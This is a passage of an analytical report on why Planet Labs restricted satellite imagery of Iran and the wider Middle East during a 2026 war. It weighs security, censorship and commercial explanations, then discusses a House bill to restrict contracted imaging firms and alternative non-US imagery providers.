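| The first delay covered the Gulf states but not Iran | Fits | Fits for the deaths in Kuwait, but not for the Minab school | Fits if officials had advised it |
| Planet then withheld images of Iran itself | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |
| The hold lasted far longer than two weeks | Fits only in part | Fits | Fits |
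| The area included Gaza and southern Lebanon | Fits only for Israeli troops | Fits | Fits |
| Core customers kept immediate access | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Planet promised to release some images in the public interest | Fits | Fits poorly | Neutral |
| Planet reopened Iran in July while most of the region stayed restricted | Fits | Fits in part | Neutral |

Planet's first delay, announced on 6 March, left out Iran, which counts against the idea that the company acted to suppress evidence about the school. By then several newsrooms had used its pictures to link the United States to the strike, and officials who wanted to prevent more such reports would have started with Iran. The delay did cover Kuwait, where a Planet image had shown the site of six American deaths, but American troops there were also under attack, so the delay may have been meant to protect them.

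The security explanation is weakest for images of Iran. Iran could inspect the damage from American bombs at its own bases without satellite images, and few American troops were there to protect. The images might still have shown Iran which of its hiding places were visible from above, or exposed a rescue team on the ground. Planet announced the indefinite hold the day after an American aircraft went down in south-western Iran. Officials could have wanted to protect the rescuers or to keep the wreck out of the news, so the timing supports both explanations. The timing may also be a coincidence, because the request covered most of the Middle East, far more than the area where the aircraft went down.

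Planet released its images of Iran first, in July, which made sense if they did little to endanger American troops. This sequence is also consistent with avoiding embarrassment, because BBC News used the restored images mainly to show damage to Iran's forces, while most American bases remained in the restricted area. But the same images could reveal other strikes that had hit civilians, so officials determined to hide such mistakes would have had good reason to object to their release.

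Commercial dependence cannot be the whole explanation either, because Planet was already a major defence contractor in the first week of the war, when it supplied the images of damaged American bases that appeared in the press. The best-documented change between then and April is that the government made a request.

Continued access for core customers fits all three explanations, so it doesn't help us choose between them. Military users needed the images to fight, were unlikely to publish them, and provided most of Planet's revenue. The text of the government's request would be far more useful, especially if it included a reason or a map. The government would have had to state its reason in a formal directive.

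### The House committee's proposal

Congress may tighten the government's control over these companies. On 20 July the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its annual intelligence bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which was introduced in the House on 9 July as H.R. 9624. According to the committee's summary, the bill would "enforce restrictions" on imaging companies under contract with the US government, to stop them from making public "sensitive imagery that could harm national security". The committee does not define "sensitive" in the summary or identify who would decide.

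According to Militarnyi, the committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate these companies. The summary does not mention this plan, but the radar satellite company ICEYE told Payload that the director would need to give companies "a seat at the table" in building an oversight process, which suggests that ICEYE expects the details to come later.

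Payload concludes that the bill would effectively end satellite companies' ability to regulate themselves, but the committee's wording covers only companies with government contracts. Those include both Planet and Vantor, and a company that gets most of its revenue from defence could hardly give up its contracts to avoid being covered.

Contracts would let the government restrict Tier 1 satellites, which shutter control does not reach. They might also let it avoid the licensing rules' language about limiting restrictions to the smallest area and shortest period, unless officials wrote similar limits into the plan. The 2001 purchase worked in much the same way, except that the government paid for one satellite's images of one country for a limited time.

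The same bill would encourage intelligence agencies to use more commercial images, according to Payload. That would bring the companies more business and make them more dependent on the government.

The proposal is still some way from becoming law. The committee approved the bill in a closed meeting, and Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) notes that the final version of the previous year's bill left out the House's main reforms on open-source intelligence. At the end of November, Militarnyi still described the plan as a committee request.

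### Providers outside US control

Greer co-founded Common Space, a non-profit that wants to launch a satellite for aid groups and journalists. He told Columbia Journalism Review that the group was looking for a way to avoid "a financial entanglement with the US government or any government". Greer has an alternative to promote when he criticises Planet, but he also knows the industry from the inside.

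Common Space has not yet raised the money to build and launch its satellite. It also needs safeguards against misuse, since an armed group could pose as a charity as easily as Iran could use a front company to buy from Planet. And it needs to be outside American jurisdiction, for which a foreign address is not enough. The US licensing rules apply to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, and to anyone operating a satellite from the United States. Those rules define the operator as whoever makes the final decision on what the satellite photographs. If that person were American, Common Space would still need a US licence.

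A licence alone might not matter much, because if other foreign companies sold comparable images, the satellite would be in Tier 1 and exempt from directives. Common Space could also refuse a request more easily than Planet, because it would have no government contracts to lose. But it would be subject to the laws of whichever country it chose, and one satellite could not photograph the whole region every day as the Doves do.

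Newsrooms and aid groups can also buy from existing foreign companies. Some experts told Columbia Journalism Review that the blackout could permanently shift business from American companies to them. Governments had already become more interested in owning satellites after Ukraine lost access to images bought by the United States in 2025. However, foreign sellers have governments and large customers of their own.

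Publicly funded satellites avoid commercial pressure but depend on political support. The Trump administration has withdrawn funding from the next mission of Landsat, NASA's series of Earth-imaging satellites, and told NASA to study whether private companies could take over. Researchers warned that this could expose Landsat to the same pressures as Planet. Europe's Sentinel satellites are outside US control.
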